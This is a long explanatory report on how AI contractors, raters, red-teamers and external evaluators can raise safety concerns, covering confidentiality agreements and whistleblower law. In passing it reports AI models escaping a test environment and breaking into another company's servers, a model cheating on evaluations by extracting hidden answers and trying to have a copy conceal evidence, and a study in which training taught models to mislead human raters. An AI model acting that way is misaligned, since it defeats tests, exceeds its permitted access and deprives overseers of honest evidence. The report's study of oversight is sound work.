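# Reporting Channels for AI Contractors, Data Annotators, Red-Teamers and External Evaluators

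## Who sees AI models from outside the company

A reporting channel is a named route for raising a concern with someone who has a duty to receive and answer it. Most large companies have one for their own staff. Many of the people who see how an AI model behaves before the public does, however, are employed elsewhere. They rate its answers for an hourly fee, try to break it under a short contract, test it for a research organisation or a government, or run the servers on which customers use it. If one of them notices something dangerous, what happens next depends on contracts, company policies and whistleblower laws written mostly with employees in mind.

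The models discussed here come from frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable systems. Each developer spreads work on a model across a long chain of other organisations, and a person's place in that chain determines how much they see and when.

### Raters, platforms and outsourcing firms

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers use human judgements to improve it. In the simplest version, a rater reads a question and two of the model's answers and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, then trains the main model to produce answers that score well on that prediction. Raters also write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Increasingly, they write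 rubrics too, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, and software uses these to grade the model's attempts. Raters therefore see the model's behaviour while the developer can still change it, though they usually see one answer at a time.

Much of this work reaches people through online platforms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen between skilled professionals and the developers. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) notes that start-ups in this market usually hire professionals as contractors rather than employees.

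*You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's article for The Verge and New York Magazine, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a data annotator called Katya (a pseudonym, because like most workers in the article she feared retaliation). She signed a contract with Mercor, agreed to a background check and put monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a chat channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and rubrics. Nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for; managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped two days after she started. Her next job was to score a chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions in conversations with what looked like real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. Raters can therefore see a model after its release as well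 as before.

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and roughly two thirds of revenue went to contractors, according to figures that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March and had not resumed it by July. A platform in that position has a reason not to annoy a client, and a rater's concern would be about that client. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that large technology firms, developers of open models and Fortune 500 companies now buy the services Mercor built for frontier labs, so a rater who hears only of "the client" has more companies to guess from.

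Other raters work for an outsourcing firm that sells their labour to a developer, sometimes through other firms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour. Most (87%) said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those with time targets said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. The sample is small and the union has an interest in the result, but the answers matter for safety because a person rushing through unfamiliar work is less likely to notice a problem with the model. Of the workers surveyed, 74% were concerned about the technology's role in spreading disinformation, and 54% about surveillance.

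### Red-teamers, evaluators and government testers

Red-teamers deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a crime, so that the developer can repair the weakness. Some developers recruit them directly. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, for example, mentions a standing Red Teaming Network. Others buy the service from the firms that supply raters. Appen's *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models* lists red-teaming alongside preference rating and independent model evaluation. Red-teaming is also a job category on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which counted 4,968 openings on 60 platforms on 5 December 2026. The same freelancer may do both rating and red-teaming. The developer pays red-teamers, directly or through a firm, to report bad outputs. Reporting is harder when a red-teamer finds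 a fault outside the brief, or sees the developer release the model with the fault still in it.

Evaluation organisations carry out pre-deployment testing, which examines what a model can do before the public gets it, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or deceive the people overseeing it. They usually work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. It said it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. This is better access than outside evaluators have often had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outside evaluations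 until recently often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Any warning evaluators give at that stage comes after the launch date has been set.

Evaluators get deeper access to models than raters do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some evaluators models with fewer safeguards and showing others the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and payment does not depend on the results. In return, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. METR had similar terms with several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and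 then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

In 2026, a few outside evaluators began working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically in its offices. In the earliest, one METR researcher spent three weeks in March attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. A larger round began in November, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*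 (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months, examining models in training, in evaluations and in internal use.

How embedded these people are is in dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of that. Transluce, a participant, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

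Publicly funded government institutes also test models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the data or expertise. For example, a government tester may know things about weapons that nobody at the developer knows. But these testers' access is not secure, and can depend on a foreign government's decisions. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. By October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the Trump administration had withdrawn its request that American developers not share models with the institute before release.

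### Cloud and product partners

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to developers and also sell access to developers' models. Product partners build a model into their own software. Engineers at these companies learn about the model through security alerts, odd patterns of use, customer complaints and, where the contract allows, the content of requests, although evaluating it isn't their job. They see most of this after release, though a partner preparing for a launch may get a version early. The partner pays these engineers' salaries. The developer pays the partner for computing power, and the partner earns money from selling the model, so raising a concern can affect a large commercial relationship. The Hugging Face break-in shows how an ordinary technology company can end up holding evidence. The intrusion took place on Hugging Face's servers, though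 the company had no part in the test that went wrong.

### When a concern becomes whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is reporting danger or wrongdoing that a person knows about through their work. Internal reporting goes to a manager, a hotline or the board. Regulator reporting goes to a public authority, such as an attorney general or a specialised agency. Public reporting goes to the press or straight onto the internet. A protected disclosure is a report that nobody may legally punish the person for making or sue them over for breach of confidence. Whether a report is protected depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. For example, a disclosure that is protected when sent to a regulator can be a breach of contract when given to a newspaper.

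Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, that insiders are much better able than regulators to detect risks in the AI industry. They cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5%. Fraud leaves a victim and a paper trail, so these figures may not apply to a model that misbehaves in one conversation out of a thousand. Ganz and Koch propose protecting contractors, consultants and the staff of evaluation organisations. They do not ask American legislators to protect public disclosures, even in an emergency, because US law has no precedent for doing so. International best practice does protect such disclosures in cases of grave danger.

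The guide also describes a legal risk for red-teamers and evaluators, whose job is to find problems. Lawyers call what people say in the course of their duties "duty speech", and some American states do not reliably protect it. An employer there can argue that the person was only doing their job and so was never a whistleblower.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that American law generally protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many of the most serious AI risks do not yet involve breaking a law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would narrow this gap.

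### Five stages

A concern has to get through five stages before it does any good. Suppose a rater with a job like Katya's second one reads several real conversations in which the chatbot recommends a painkiller dose well above the safe limit.

1. Someone recognises the problem. The scoring form asks about tone and about following instructions. The answers are polite and to the point, the rater has no medical training and a few minutes per task, and the chatbot gets full marks.
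2. The person is free to speak. This time the rater spots the dose. But the contract makes everything about the project confidential, and the rater assumes, rightly or wrongly, that this includes warnings.
3. There is someone to tell. The supervisor in the chat channel deals with deadlines and pay. The rater does not know which company owns the model. Then the project ends, and the channel closes with it.
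4. The person is protected. The rater has found an address to write to, and thinks about the rent. A platform does not have to dismiss anyone; it can just stop sending invitations. Employees of outsourcing firms have more to lose, as Daniel Motaung found when the firm Sama dismissed him in Kenya after he had organised his fellow content moderators.
5. Someone answers. The rater writes anyway. The message lands in a shared mailbox, nobody replies, and the chatbot goes on recommending the dose. The next time, the rater keeps quiet.

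On the last stage, Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that no action will follow. They point to European Union rules, which require an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

Repairing one stage is not enough, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the five stages independently worked 80% of the time, about 33% of concerns would get through (0.8^5). Making one stage perfect would raise that only to 41%. Nobody has measured the true rates, and the real stages are not independent, since someone who expects no answer is less likely to speak up.

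Some concerns do reach the company. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a cyber test. Looking for problems was those partners' job, and they already had a working relationship with the company.

### Four positions

Most outsiders are further away than that. Four imaginary people cover most of the range.

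- The freelance rater takes projects from a platform at an hourly rate. She sees single answers or conversations, does not know whose model produced them, and can lose her income without anyone formally ending her contract.
- The employee of an outsourcing firm rates and sometimes red-teams for one large client, whose name he probably knows. He has a manager and an employment contract, but both belong to the supplier. The developer is at least one company away.
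- The researcher at an independent evaluator tests unreleased models and can read their reasoning. She understands what she sees better than the others do, and she has contacts at the developer. She has also signed the most detailed confidentiality terms of the four, and if the developer takes offence, her whole organisation may lose access to the next model.
- The engineer at a cloud partner keeps a developer's model running for business customers. He is an ordinary employee of a big company, with its hotline and its legal department. That hotline exists for misconduct at his own employer, and what worries him is in the logs of somebody else's product.

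## What raters can recognise from the tasks they are given

A rater can report only what a task shows, which is often one answer to one question. Developers and their suppliers divide the work into small tasks, mostly for ordinary business reasons, and how they divide it determines which dangers a rater can recognise.

### How developers divide the work

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to answer medical questions better. It has the model answer 50,000 questions twice and sends the pairs of answers to a supplier, under a project name and with guidelines on what makes an answer good. The supplier's platform shows raters the pairs one at a time. Their scores go back to the developer, which may train the model on them, use them to compare two versions of the model, or discard them, and the raters never learn which it did.

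There are good reasons for most of this. Nobody could judge 50,000 pairs alone, and competitors would like to know what a developer is working on. Raters who know whose model they are judging may also go easy on it, which is why researchers hide the same kind of information from raters in their experiments. But the arrangement removes most of the context a rater would need to see what the work is for.

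Ismail (a pseudonym) transcribed Somali audio for the data supplier Appen while living in a refugee camp in Kenya. In Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), he describes two-minute clips in no particular order, with someone in a market followed by someone talking about security in the city. The platform hid even the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends asked each other what the work was about but never worked it out. A manager of Somali teams knew the technical aim of his projects but not always why the client wanted the data. Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, two of which mention Somali. Even the reporters, who had seen those contracts, could not tell whether Ismail's clips were part of them.

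Many of the raters whom the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity interviewed in 2025 knew that they worked on Google products, although a supplier or its subcontractor paid them. But they lacked a stable idea of what the job involved. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A fact-checker in Florida said that instructions went through three or four revisions in a row. A rater at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic had become good at judging a model's accuracy and tone, but then her tasks changed without warning, and she now does something different every day.

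This constant change makes problems harder to recognise. Raters who judge the same kind of answer for months learn what is normal and may notice when it shifts. When the tasks change daily, they do not learn this, and a troubling new instruction looks much like the other revisions that week.

The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints are probably over-represented. But the findings fit the account by Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), which describes fragmented supply chains, very short contracts and many workers with no written terms in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

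### Project Maven

The clearest case of a purpose hidden from workers dates from October 2017, when Google sent overhead images to CrowdFlower, a microtask platform later renamed Figure Eight. Workers there marked buildings, trees and other objects. The Intercept (2019) reported that their labels helped train software for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to sort drone video and help analysts choose targets.

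Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. He said customers could show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. A former worker said the platform usually gave some reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, without naming the company that would receive the data.

At Google, several employees resigned over Maven and others protested openly, and the company announced that it would not renew the work. Pleskow had heard of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers, but this was a sales executive speaking at a trade show, and workers with qualms may have had nobody to tell. Still, the difference is about what one would expect, because both groups contributed to the same system but only Google's employees knew what it was for. The crowdworkers could not have learned its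 purpose by studying the images more closely, since a building seen from above looks the same whether the customer makes maps or selects targets.

Hiding the purpose of a task also produces suspicions that may be unfounded. One worker in the Communications Workers of America study had labelled satellite images and wondered what they were for. Another assumed the work would be used in warfare and policing. A developer could settle some of these worries with one sentence naming itself and the purpose of the work. Kenya's Data Labellers Association asks for both disclosures.

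### Harmful outputs and troubling instructions

Raters can recognise a harmful output even when the work is divided among many people, because all the evidence is on the screen. One rater told the union's researchers about a model output that recommended ginkgo as a way to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. The rater knew this was false. Recognising the error required some medical knowledge, but the rater didn't need to know the model's version, its launch date or the developer's plans.

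Raters also see the instructions, since they cannot follow a rule they have not read. The best evidence comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose "AI tutors" label and correct the answers of its chatbot, Grok. Unlike most raters, the tutors in these reports were xAI's own staff. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) describes the company cutting at least 500 people from its own annotation team. The tutors knew whose model it was and what it was called, and their managers worked at the same company.

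They could also read what xAI wanted Grok to be. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes a training document with ten principles and a set of sample answers, each graded as a model answer or a violation. It required tutors to flag legal problems, including anything that sexualised children. Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. They had a document to base that judgement on, and Ismail did not.

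The tutors later saw xAI change its rules on sexual material. The company had originally advised people to skip such material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. By summer 2025, one person working on the image generator had been told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. From that spring onwards, this person often saw requests for Grok to "undress" somebody, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. That figure deserves little weight, because it is one person's impression of whatever tasks came up. The scandal over such images broke around the start of 2026, when Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, by one campaign group's estimate. Somebody in a labelling job had therefore seen the problem more than six months before most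 of the public did.

Business Insider (2025) interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers about sexual content. Twelve described large volumes of explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse images, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Some said that Grok had produced such material. These workers could recognise the material and had a way to report it. In Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025), they describe an internal system for flagging illegal content, which kept it out of future training data, and say they later had to tell a manager too.

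### Trends, purposes and release decisions

Even these well-placed insiders could not see much beyond their own queue. Herald Business, citing The Information, reported that two former employees said more than half of Grok's traffic was sexual. A tutor who spends all day on explicit audio cannot work that out from the tasks, because the clips might represent half of everything users do or a small fraction selected for labelling. Developers choose what they send to raters and have good reason to send difficult material, so a rater's sample is a poor guide to overall use.

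A rater cannot always tell what an instruction is for. Labels on nude images can train a generator to make them or a filter to block them, and the labelling may look identical. If raters used to skip these images and now label them, that change is worth reporting, but a rater who states as fact that the company has decided to produce such images is making an inference that may be wrong.

Raters also cannot see what happens after they report an item. An xAI tutor who pressed the flag button saw the item disappear. Tangermann notes in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that xAI filed no reports for 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. That was the year before the interviews, so it does not show what happened to the tutors' flags. It does show that the centre, and presumably xAI's legal department,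 had information about the company's reporting that the tutors did not see.

Problems with release decisions are even harder for raters to recognise. A rater who marks an answer as dangerous does not know whether the developer later retrained that version, scrapped it or released it. A GlobalLogic worker on a Google project told the Communications Workers of America that companies should not be releasing these models because they were not ready. That general judgement may be sound, coming from someone who reads a great many answers, but a regulator would want to know whether a particular fault was in a particular product at launch and whether the company knew. A rater can identify the fault, but someone else has to establish the other facts.

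### Faults that raters look at and miss

Raters often won't recognise a harmful output when they see one, and training on human ratings can make recognition harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in an experiment. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on raters' preferences described in the previous section.

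The researchers used RLHF to train two small open models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward signals, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval.

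People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count mistakes.

| Task and reward signal | Share of all judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
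|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. Approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Carelessness does not explain this, because the evaluators earned more for right answers, used their full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

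The models had become better at appearing correct. The reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and coherent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs passed.

The experiment is two years old, used models of about seven billion parameters and covered only two tasks, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to current chatbots. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously. If training corrects the errors raters catch and leaves the ones they miss, a quarter with few complaints is weak evidence that a model is sound. These evaluators also had an easier job than many working raters, because they knew they were looking for errors and the researchers had trained them and checked their skills.

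In the Communications Workers of America survey, 46% of respondents said that several times a week or more they received tasks they had not been trained for. This figure is more informative than the headline 87% for inadequate training, which includes everyone who did not answer "never". More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. One worker for the supplier Telus described getting five minutes to check a video that might last three hours.

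Passing a task on can be right if it reaches someone who knows the subject. Google used to encourage raters of its Gemini model to do this when they lacked the expertise. The report says the policy changed in late 2024, and raters were to judge the parts they understood. Under that rule, the painkiller advice in the earlier example could still get full marks. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, recalled an instruction to ask Gemini when he didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on research. A model that got a fact wrong may well repeat the error when a rater asks it to check.

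### Adding up weak reports

A single rater's sighting is weak evidence. Many together can be strong, as an illustrative calculation shows. The numbers are invented.

Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 5,000 outputs. A platform randomly assigns outputs to a thousand raters, who each judge 2,400 in a quarter. On average, a rater sees the fault 0.48 times (2,400 ÷ 5,000). The chance of never seeing it is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,400, or about 62%. Another 30% of raters see it once, and about 8% see it twice or more. The pooled record of 2.4 million outputs contains about 480 instances.

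A rater in the 30% sees one strange answer in three months, among many others that are strange in different ways. The rater marks it down and takes the next task. Even the 80 or so people who see the fault twice have little evidence of it.

Individual raters are even less able to see changes over time. If the fault became twice as common, 38% of raters would still not see it at all in the next quarter. But the pooled count would rise from about 480 to 960, whereas chance alone would move it by only about 20.

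Reports are useful even to a developer that already holds the pooled scores, because scores record only what the rating form covers. If the form covers only tone and instruction-following, 480 dangerous answers can receive excellent marks, and raters can use a report to describe the danger.

Few sightings would become reports. Suppose raters recognise the fault in 30% of cases and report one in ten of those. That leaves about 14 reports, almost certainly from 14 different people. If the raters work through five suppliers that each keep their own complaints, each supplier would receive about three reports, probably sent to different supervisors, and each report would look like an isolated case. If all the reports went to a single inbox, whoever read it would see 14 descriptions of the same fault.

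A central channel would therefore have to accept reports that look too thin to pursue, because almost no rater can have proof of a pattern. A report such as "This answer seemed dangerous, item number such-and-such, Tuesday afternoon" should be enough. The item number is important because a rater who does not know the client or the model's version can still give it, and the supplier and the developer can trace it to both. The channel also has to cover multiple suppliers, so the developer or an outside body must run it.

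Real faults aren't spread randomly among raters, which can make them easier or harder to notice. If the fault occurs only in questions about medicines, and all of those go to a team of 50 nurses, each nurse sees it nearly ten times and the team will probably notice it without pooling their observations. If the same questions go to people with no medical training, all 480 instances may go unnoticed.

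The other difficulty is false alarms. If raters wrongly reported 1 in 1,000 sound outputs, there would be 2,400 mistaken reports and at most 480 correct ones. Sorting reports by subject would help, because correct ones describe the same fault while mistaken ones will tend to scatter over many subjects. Someone then has to ask the model the same question many more times and count how often the fault recurs. For an unreleased model, only the developer and the evaluators it has given access can do that.

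## What confidentiality agreements forbid and what they cannot forbid

Many raters accept a confidentiality agreement with a click to get to their first task. Read literally, the agreement may well forbid even a two-line report that they want to send months later. Several laws override such agreements, but legislators wrote most of them to cover reports of lawbreaking, so they do little to help a rater worried about an answer that is dangerous but legal.

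### What raters and vendor staff sign

*Conduct & confidentiality*, a page from HumanSignal, the company behind the labelling platform Label Studio, requires contractors to keep "task content, client names, or any project details" on the platform, even after a project ends. A companion page, *Confidentiality and NDA Obligations*, adds guidelines and data to the list and warns that some projects have their own non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Contractors accept the basic agreement when they sign up.

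That sentence has no end date and no exception for warnings. The full contract may contain such an exception, and American law gives the company a reason to include one, but a busy contractor will remember the sentence. A rater who wrote to the developer about the painkiller dose would also be sending task content outside the platform, even though the developer is the only company that could fix the model.

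Other terms are broader. For one data-collection project, Instawork, a platform for temporary work, treats its methods, procedures and client locations as confidential. While on the job, contractors also may not communicate "any observations made" during it, which covers nearly anything they might want to warn about.

Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue for breach of it. Apple asks workers supplied by its vendors to click through a "binding agreement between you and Apple" that covers confidentiality and the ownership of inventions. Apple can therefore sue these workers for breach itself, even though another company employs or engages them. A worker in this position may owe a duty of confidentiality to both companies, and permission from one to disclose something does not bind the other.

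Clients can do this without becoming employers. Under Appen's (2021) customer terms, the people doing the work are Appen's independent contractors, not the customer's employees. This matters because some of the protective laws discussed below apply only to agreements with an employer.

Few companies would bother to sue a freelance rater, because they have cheaper options. Claru's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* lets the customer bar particular people from future projects at its sole discretion. The rating platform Outlier can close an account without notice, according to DeleteMe's *Is Outlier AI a Scam*. The same post describes an indemnity clause that makes contributors cover Outlier's legal costs if their work leads to claims, including claims over confidentiality. Such a clause can frighten someone who earns $15 an hour even if no dispute ever reaches a tribunal. American contributors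 must also take disputes to private arbitration and give up class actions. DeleteMe sells privacy services and is summarising someone else's terms, so the details need checking against the current contract.

Red-teamers who find work through such platforms can expect similar terms. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for the faults they find, do at least invite people to report. The company usually pays on condition that the finder stays silent until it has repaired the fault. This works less well for models than for software bugs, because the company may decide that a model's behaviour is not a fault and never make the repair that would end the silence.

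### METR's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI used its right to approve its assessors' publications when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under what METR calls a "standard NDA". OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a safety questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the results.

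The post reported that METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The cheating also affected METR's main measurement, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Sol's was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It also reported that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

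OpenAI's approval did not keep bad news out. In a footnote, METR says the two sides had an "informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it did not change any of its conclusions or its tone because of the review. It may freely publish anything based only on information that is now public, which suggests that its duty to keep each piece of information confidential ends when OpenAI makes that information public.

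According to the footnote, OpenAI would also have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still defends the arrangement, arguing that developers can share specific technical details more readily if those details are not passed on, and that it is very reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. It calls the evaluation an excellent step forward.

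METR's candour is useful because most readers would not have guessed how much depended on goodwill. But this was an easy test, because METR did not think Sol's abilities were significantly beyond those of other leading models or that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Nobody knows whether the understanding would hold if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the proof was in the confidential answers. METR mentions no exception for telling a regulator. Developers' rights to redact reports of embedded assessments raise the same problem.

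### Why developers want secrecy

Some kind of NDA is close to unavoidable, partly because of trade secret law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A developer that let thousands of raters discuss its guidelines in public could lose trade secret protection for them.

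LawAI, a legal research group that favours stronger whistleblower protection, takes developers' other reasons for confidentiality seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) just by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A red-teamer's method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot is hazardous for as long as it works. The conversations that Katya scored appeared to come from real users, who presumably did not expect a newspaper to publish their English practice.

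These arguments are strong against publication but much weaker against a confidential report. They hardly apply to a report to the developer, since a company learns no rival's secrets by hearing about its own model. Reports to a regulator fall in between, because regulators can leak information or have it stolen. LawAI suggests that an official channel built to handle such material would partly address that concern.

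A confidentiality agreement can keep work secret and still allow whistleblower reports. The US Justice Department rule *Whistleblower Protection in Intelligence-Related Non-Disclosure Agreement* requires the department's contracting officers to make sure that its intelligence-related NDAs contain a whistleblower protection provision. Stricter terms seem hard to justify for work such as rating a chatbot's tone.

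### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the best-known dispute over AI companies' contracts, which became public in 2024, OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a broad agreement and losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreement combined a non-disclosure clause, which forbids passing on confidential information, with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism. The non-disparagement clause reaches further because it covers even criticism based entirely on public facts. According to LawAI, former staff would have had to avoid criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives.

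Current and former employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI, and their lawyers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the provisions from future contracts, but LawAI points out that the law that had allowed them did not change. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but whistleblowers cannot count on this in advance, and the uncertainty deters people from reporting.

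A confidentiality clause can silence people even when it has no legal force, so voiding one helps only those who find out that it is void. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, Layla Moran (2026), a British member of parliament, describes a group of women who reported sexual assaults at their Oxford college. The college then asked each of them to sign a gagging order. The orders were not legally binding, but the women believed they could not talk to friends, family or doctors, because the college also controlled their degrees. A platform that controls someone's next project has similar power on a smaller scale.

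### Rules that override the contract

Five existing rules limit what confidentiality agreements can forbid. All of them cover some people who are not employees, but they differ on what a person may report and to whom.

| Rule | People covered | Subject of the report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 USC 1833(b) | Any individual | Suspected violation of law | US federal, state or local officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
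| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible violation of securities law | SEC staff |
| US federal contracting clause 52.203-19 | Employees and subcontractors of government contractors | Waste, fraud or abuse on a government contract | Federal investigators or law enforcement |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43J | Workers, including some agency and contract workers | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to health or safety, environmental damage and some other matters | The employer or a listed regulator; others under stricter tests |
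| EU Whistleblower Directive, Article 24 | Workers, self-employed people, suppliers' staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | An internal channel or an authority; the public in some cases |

The Defend Trade Secrets Act is the most useful to American contractors. Its immunity covers both criminal and civil liability, and an employer must give notice of it in any contract that governs confidential information. GovInfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* shows that "employee" includes contractors and consultants for this purpose. A rating platform that engages freelancers in the United States should therefore tell them about the immunity. The penalty for omitting the notice is mild. The company can still sue, but it cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or its legal fees from the person it failed to notify.

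The immunity has two gaps. It protects against claims under trade secret law but not against claims for breach of contract, which the person would have to fight on other grounds. The officials on the list are also American, so it would not protect a rater in Nairobi who wrote to a Kenyan ministry.

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede an individual from talking to the Commission's staff about a possible securities law violation. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* lists enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement as an example. The rule also applies outside employment. The National Law Review describes a settlement with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their clients, and ACC, an association of company lawyers, notes that the Commission has also pursued companies with no publicly traded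 shares. The rule covers a safety concern only if it also involves investors, for instance if a developer told them that a model had passed a test it had failed.

A blunter rule bars federal contractors from making employees or subcontractors sign agreements that restrict lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. GovInfo's *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2020) also requires contractors to tell people that any older such restriction has lapsed, and to copy the rule into their subcontracts. A companion provision, *Prohibition on Contracting with Entities that Require Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements* (2017), requires bidders to promise compliance before they win the work. Official forms for classified information stay in force. Copying the rule into subcontracts is a good idea for an industry with chains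 of suppliers. But the rule covers only work on a government contract, and somebody like Ismail, who never learned whom the audio was for, could not tell whether it applied to him.

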